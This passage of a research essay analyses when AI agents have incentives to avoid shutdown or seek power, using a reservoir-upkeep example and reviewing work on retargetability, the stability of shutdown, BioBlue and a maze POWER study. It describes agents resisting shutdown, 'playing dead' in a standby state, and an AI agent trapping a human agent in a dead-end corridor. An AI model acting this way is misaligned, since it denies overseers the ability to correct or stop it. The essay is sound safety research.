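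Tarsney thinks that power predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. No position can be worth more than absolute power to an agent that maximises expected utility. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries. He expects the convergence results to be much less informative about agents in a world with many competitors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they value, and about agents whose prospects are already very good without seeking power.

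Those prospects depend on the goal and the discount factor. A machine that fails with probability 0.01 per step already has more than 90 per cent of the highest possible upkeep value at $\gamma=0.9$, but only about 9 per cent at $\gamma=0.999$. Absolute power would therefore offer the most to a patient upkeep machine that lacks some of the responses it needs, and nothing to one that can already hold the band with certainty.

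Patience also changes what counts as nearly absolute power. Suppose a machine controls almost everything but still has a 0.0001 chance of failing permanently at each step. For the upkeep goal, this control is worth 99 per cent as much as absolute power at $\gamma=0.99$, but only half as much at $\gamma=0.9999$. For a one-off task with 100 steps to go, it is worth 99 per cent as much at both discount factors.

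## What is known about trained agents

The calculations so far assume an agent that follows an optimal policy for a stated reward function and discount factor. Training doesn't guarantee such an agent. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) notes that even capable reinforcement-learning algorithms may not produce policies that are best understood as optimising the reward. Reward changes the network during training, but its behaviour in new situations depends on how those changes generalise.

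### The discount factor in training and the horizon in use

Training a machine with $\gamma=0.999$ doesn't necessarily give it a horizon of 1,000 steps, partly because the training may never test the horizon. In the deterministic reservoir, the upkeep goal has the same optimal policies at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, so good behaviour there is compatible with any horizon. The horizon matters only when the machine faces a trade-off between present and future, such as a detour that removes a shutdown hazard.

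Stopping the training early can also shorten the horizon. Value iteration, a standard solution method, can start with a value of 0 for every state and then update all the values in repeated sweeps. After $k$ sweeps, the estimated value of holding level 2 is

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma},$$

which counts only $k$ steps of reward. At $\gamma=0.999$, 100 sweeps give an estimate of 95, although the true value is 1,000. A machine that acts on these estimates would refuse a 200-step detour, because they don't yet include any reward that far away.

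When a language model is told to keep the reservoir in its band, the instruction doesn't give a discount factor, so it doesn't specify how to weigh a lapse today against one next year. We could try to infer a discount factor from the model's choices. If it accepts detours of up to 68 steps to remove a 1 per cent hazard, it acts like an upkeep agent with $\gamma=0.99$. Such an agent should accept only about 9 steps to remove a 0.1 per cent hazard. If the model accepts 40, $\gamma=0.99$ doesn't describe its behaviour, and it isn't clear what taking $\gamma$ to 1 would mean for it. *The Veto Variable* treats whether frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost as an open empirical question.

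### Retargetability instead of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli extend the power-seeking results to agents that aren't optimal. They consider any procedure that uses a parameter $\theta$, such as a reward function, to choose between two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some permutation turns every parameter that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. If $n$ permutations do this and never produce the same parameter twice, every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many parameters that favour $B$ as favour $A$.

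The proof counts permutations much as the proofs for optimal policies do, but it does not require the agent to make the best choice. In one example, Pac-Man dies if a number from 1 to 6 is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers gives five ways to survive for one way to die, and this count does not involve a reward function. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, because changing its parameter has no effect.

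The criterion also covers a reservoir machine that often misses the best state. Suppose it settles in each of the six states with a probability proportional to $2^r$, where $r$ is that state's reward. With a reward of 5 for Off and 0 for every water level, it ends in Off with probability 32/37, or about 86 per cent. Swapping Off's reward with that of any water level reduces this to about 3 per cent. Whenever Off is likelier than all five water levels together, each of these five swaps makes staying on more likely than Off, so $n$ is 5. At least five-sixths of the goals that favour one side therefore still favour staying on.

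A learning algorithm's retargetability depends on what it can discover. Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with few rewards and many traps, and suppose that the reward depends only on the items on screen at the end of an episode. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward, so permuting the rewards can't send it elsewhere. A better algorithm might stay in the first room with a key when keys are worth more than swords, and leave to fetch a sword when the values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so show stronger tendencies to seek power.

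However, the criterion has no discount factor, and the analysis of the game uses only the screen at step 1,000. In the reservoir, a reward for having the water in the band at step 1,000 would be neither an upkeep goal nor a one-off goal as defined here. The machine could leave the reservoir empty for most of the run, but it would have a reason to avoid shutdown until step 1,000 and none afterwards. Treating whole histories as outcomes would cover both original goals, but the theorem would still only count parameters. It wouldn't measure how much an agent would give up to avoid shutdown, or for how long.

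Even an obedient system can be retargetable. Suppose a language model follows any instruction to go to one of the six reservoir states and stay there. Five of the six instructions lead to a water level, so $n$ is again 5. But the model switches off as soon as someone tells it to. So even if most parameters keep a system running, that doesn't imply the system would resist an operator.

### When small changes preserve shutdown

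The theory also offers some guarantees against power-seeking. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* examines whether an agent that shuts down will still do so after a small change to its environment. Its first result covers nearly optimal policies, which from every state lose less than $\varepsilon$ compared with the best policy. The paper calls an environment safe if all such policies reach a shutdown state within $N$ steps on average.

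The paper compares environments using a bisimulation metric. Two states are close under this metric if they give similar rewards and the same actions lead from them to similar states. For each safe environment, there is a distance $\delta$ within which other environments are also safe, with $N+1$ in place of $N$ and $\varepsilon/2$ in place of $\varepsilon$. This holds only if every shutdown state is more than $\sqrt\delta$ away from all the other states.

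The reservoir machine with an upkeep goal doesn't qualify, because its nearly optimal policies keep it running for any small $\varepsilon$. A machine that has finished a one-off task doesn't qualify either if running carries no penalty. Staying on and switching off are then equally good under its goal, so adding even the smallest reward for each step of running would make every optimal policy keep it on forever.

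A penalty for running can make the theorem apply to the finished machine. If the penalty is $c$ per step, never switching off loses $c\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $c=0.001$, this loss is 0.099 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.999 at $\gamma=0.999$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, running forever is therefore nearly optimal at $\gamma=0.99$ but not at $\gamma=0.999$, where all nearly optimal policies switch the machine off within about 112 steps on average. Shutdown is more robust here when the agent is more patient, because it gives more weight to future penalties.

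Near-ties are harder to assess. Suppose Off gives a permanent reward of 0.5 per step, level 2 gives 0.4998 and the other levels give 0. At $\gamma=0.999$, holding level 2 forever instead of switching off loses about 0.2 in total, so this environment is safe with $\varepsilon=0.1$. But raising the reward at level 2 by slightly more than 0.0002 makes the optimal machine stay on forever, and the metric puts the two environments only about 0.0002 apart. At $\gamma=0.9999$, a reward difference of 0.00002 produces the same total loss, and raising the reward at level 2 by slightly more than that again makes the optimal machine stay on.

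So no single value of $\delta$ can work for every environment and every discount factor, even with $\varepsilon$ fixed. In this example, the tolerable change shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$. But if the difference in reward per step stays fixed, the reward change needed to reverse the choice doesn't shrink. The theorem establishes that a suitable $\delta$ exists for each environment, but not how $\delta$ behaves as $\gamma$ approaches 1. It therefore remains open whether near-ties at very high discount factors generally make shutdown fragile.

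The paper's example of fragile shutdown is "playing dead", in which a standby state replaces the real shutdown state. Standby gives a tiny reward $\delta$ per step, and the agent wakes from it with probability $\delta$ per step. The two states are almost identical under the metric, but the agent never shuts down for good. With six states and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the construction requires $\delta$ to be below 1/60,000 at $\gamma=0.99$ and below 1/600,000 at $\gamma=0.999$, so the agent would stay in standby for an average of more than 60,000 or 600,000 steps, respectively. Every action that used to lead to real shutdown now leads to standby, so no policy can reach real shutdown, and the failure comes as much from the shutdown mechanism as from the agent.

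For language models, the paper replaces near-optimality with a fixed policy. A state consists of the model's internal representation of its input, along with facts about the world that the model can't see. An action is the next token, roughly a word or part of a word. This version needs neither a reward function nor a discount factor. For sufficiently small changes, it bounds how much the probability of eventually shutting down can fall per unit of change:

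$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|.$$

Here $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of shutdown states, and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the other states from which shutdown is possible. If an agent shuts down with the same probability $q$ at every step, $\lambda$ is $1-q$. With one shutdown state, the bound is 110 for an agent that runs for 10 steps on average, 10,100 for one that runs for 100, and about a million for one that runs for 1,000. The guarantee weakens with roughly the square of the running time, so it is weak for upkeep tasks, which tend to run for a long time.

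Neither theorem rules out an agent that resists shutdown for a while and later allows it. The paper also points out that giving every action a $1/N$ chance of causing shutdown makes any environment safe by the paper's definition. When $N$ is large, this change is tiny and does little to make the agent safer in practice.

### Language models with something to keep steady

Experiments on upkeep tasks have so far tested whether language models can do the tasks, an ability the theory assumes. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple text-based tasks and ran each model ten times on each task, for 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history and a separate score for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers.

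The simplest task resembles the reservoir. Random changes lower a level by 1 per step on average, and the model can add to the level or wait. The model gains a point for every unit it adds. If the level is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points for each unit of distance. Both models mostly kept the level near the target, and their rare failures didn't involve runaway growth.

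Both models often failed when they had two such levels to maintain, even though the levels were independent. In one run, GPT-4o mini maintained both levels for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until that level was more than 200 units above target. In another, its additions grew to 325 units in a single step near the end. The second level was by then 10,984 units above target, so the model gained 325 points for the addition and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

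No discount factor can explain this behaviour, since adding nothing would have improved the score both immediately and later. The behaviour is therefore poor evidence for the kind of agent the theorems describe, which pursues its goal competently over a long horizon. Pihlakas and Kuriakose hypothesise that the models may have been copying their own earlier outputs or falling back on maximisation.

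In a third task, the model has to harvest a resource without running it down. By the formula in the paper, a full stock of 20 can support a harvest of 5 at every step. In one run, GPT-4o mini settled into repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 with the stock at 20, an average of three-fifths of that amount. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take so much that the resource regrew more slowly. In the last task, which rewarded balanced growth of two totals, both models tended to put everything into one of them. An explicit hint about balance reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

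Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no aggregate scores and identified the failure patterns by inspecting the logs by hand. Both models are small and date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. More importantly here, the models couldn't shut down or prevent a shutdown, and none of the tasks was the kind that ends after one success. The experiments therefore don't measure the incentive to stay on.

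### Options in a maze at two discount factors

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) vary the discount factor in *Instrumental convergence*, but their agents learn optimal policies in a small maze of 31 cells. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent learns first, and the AI agent then learns while the human agent's policy stays fixed. The agents' rewards are independent, and the researchers measure each agent's POWER for every pair of positions in the maze.

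At $\gamma=0.1$, both agents have the most POWER at nearby junctions. At $\gamma=0.99$, central positions matter more, because rewards in distant parts of the maze also count. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all pairs of positions. A negative value means one agent tends to have less POWER where the other has more.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
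|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Preventing the agents from sharing a cell reduces conflict between short-sighted agents, since both do better by keeping apart. It increases conflict between far-sighted agents, because the AI agent can now trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. The AI agent's POWER is highest where it can do this. Harris and simonsdsuo report that the advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above $\gamma=0.9$, an effective horizon of 10 steps, but they call this observation anecdotal and don't show the data.

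A longer horizon can lead an agent to value an option that a short-sighted agent ignores, but it doesn't always increase conflict. If the agents can share a cell, the correlation is weaker at the higher discount factor. The experiment averages over random rewards, so it can't distinguish an agent that has to reach a cell once from one that has to stay there.

### Upkeep and one-off tasks under the same conditions

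The coin-collecting agents that Cullen and colleagues trained could influence how long they ran. As Thorstad reports, the researchers measured the agents' neutrality by the entropy of their choice of run length,

$$-\sum_{l}\Pr(L=l)\log_2\Pr(L=l).$$

With two possible run lengths, an agent that chooses each one half the time scores 1 for neutrality, and an agent that chooses the longer run 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.47. The trained agents scored close to the maximum for both neutrality and usefulness, but their task didn't require them to keep a condition true.

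*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a shutdown test that used a series of maths problems, which is closer to a one-off task than to upkeep.

None of these experiments compares upkeep with a one-off task while keeping everything else the same. To do that, an experimenter could train two copies of an agent in the same reservoir, with the same discount factor and shutdown hazard. One copy would receive a reward only when the water first reached the band, and the other would receive one for every step the water was in the band. The experimenter could then offer both copies detours of different lengths that remove the hazard.

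By the earlier calculations, if both copies start 100 steps from the band with a 1 per cent hazard, the upkeep copy should accept detours about 1.7 times as long as the one-off copy does at $\gamma=0.99$, and about 3.4 times as long at $\gamma=0.999$. Multiplying either reward by a constant doesn't change these ratios, so a difference between the two copies couldn't come from the size of the reward alone. For a language model, the same test could use two instructions, one to bring the water into the band once and one to keep it there, but without a stated discount factor the theory wouldn't predict how long either detour should be.
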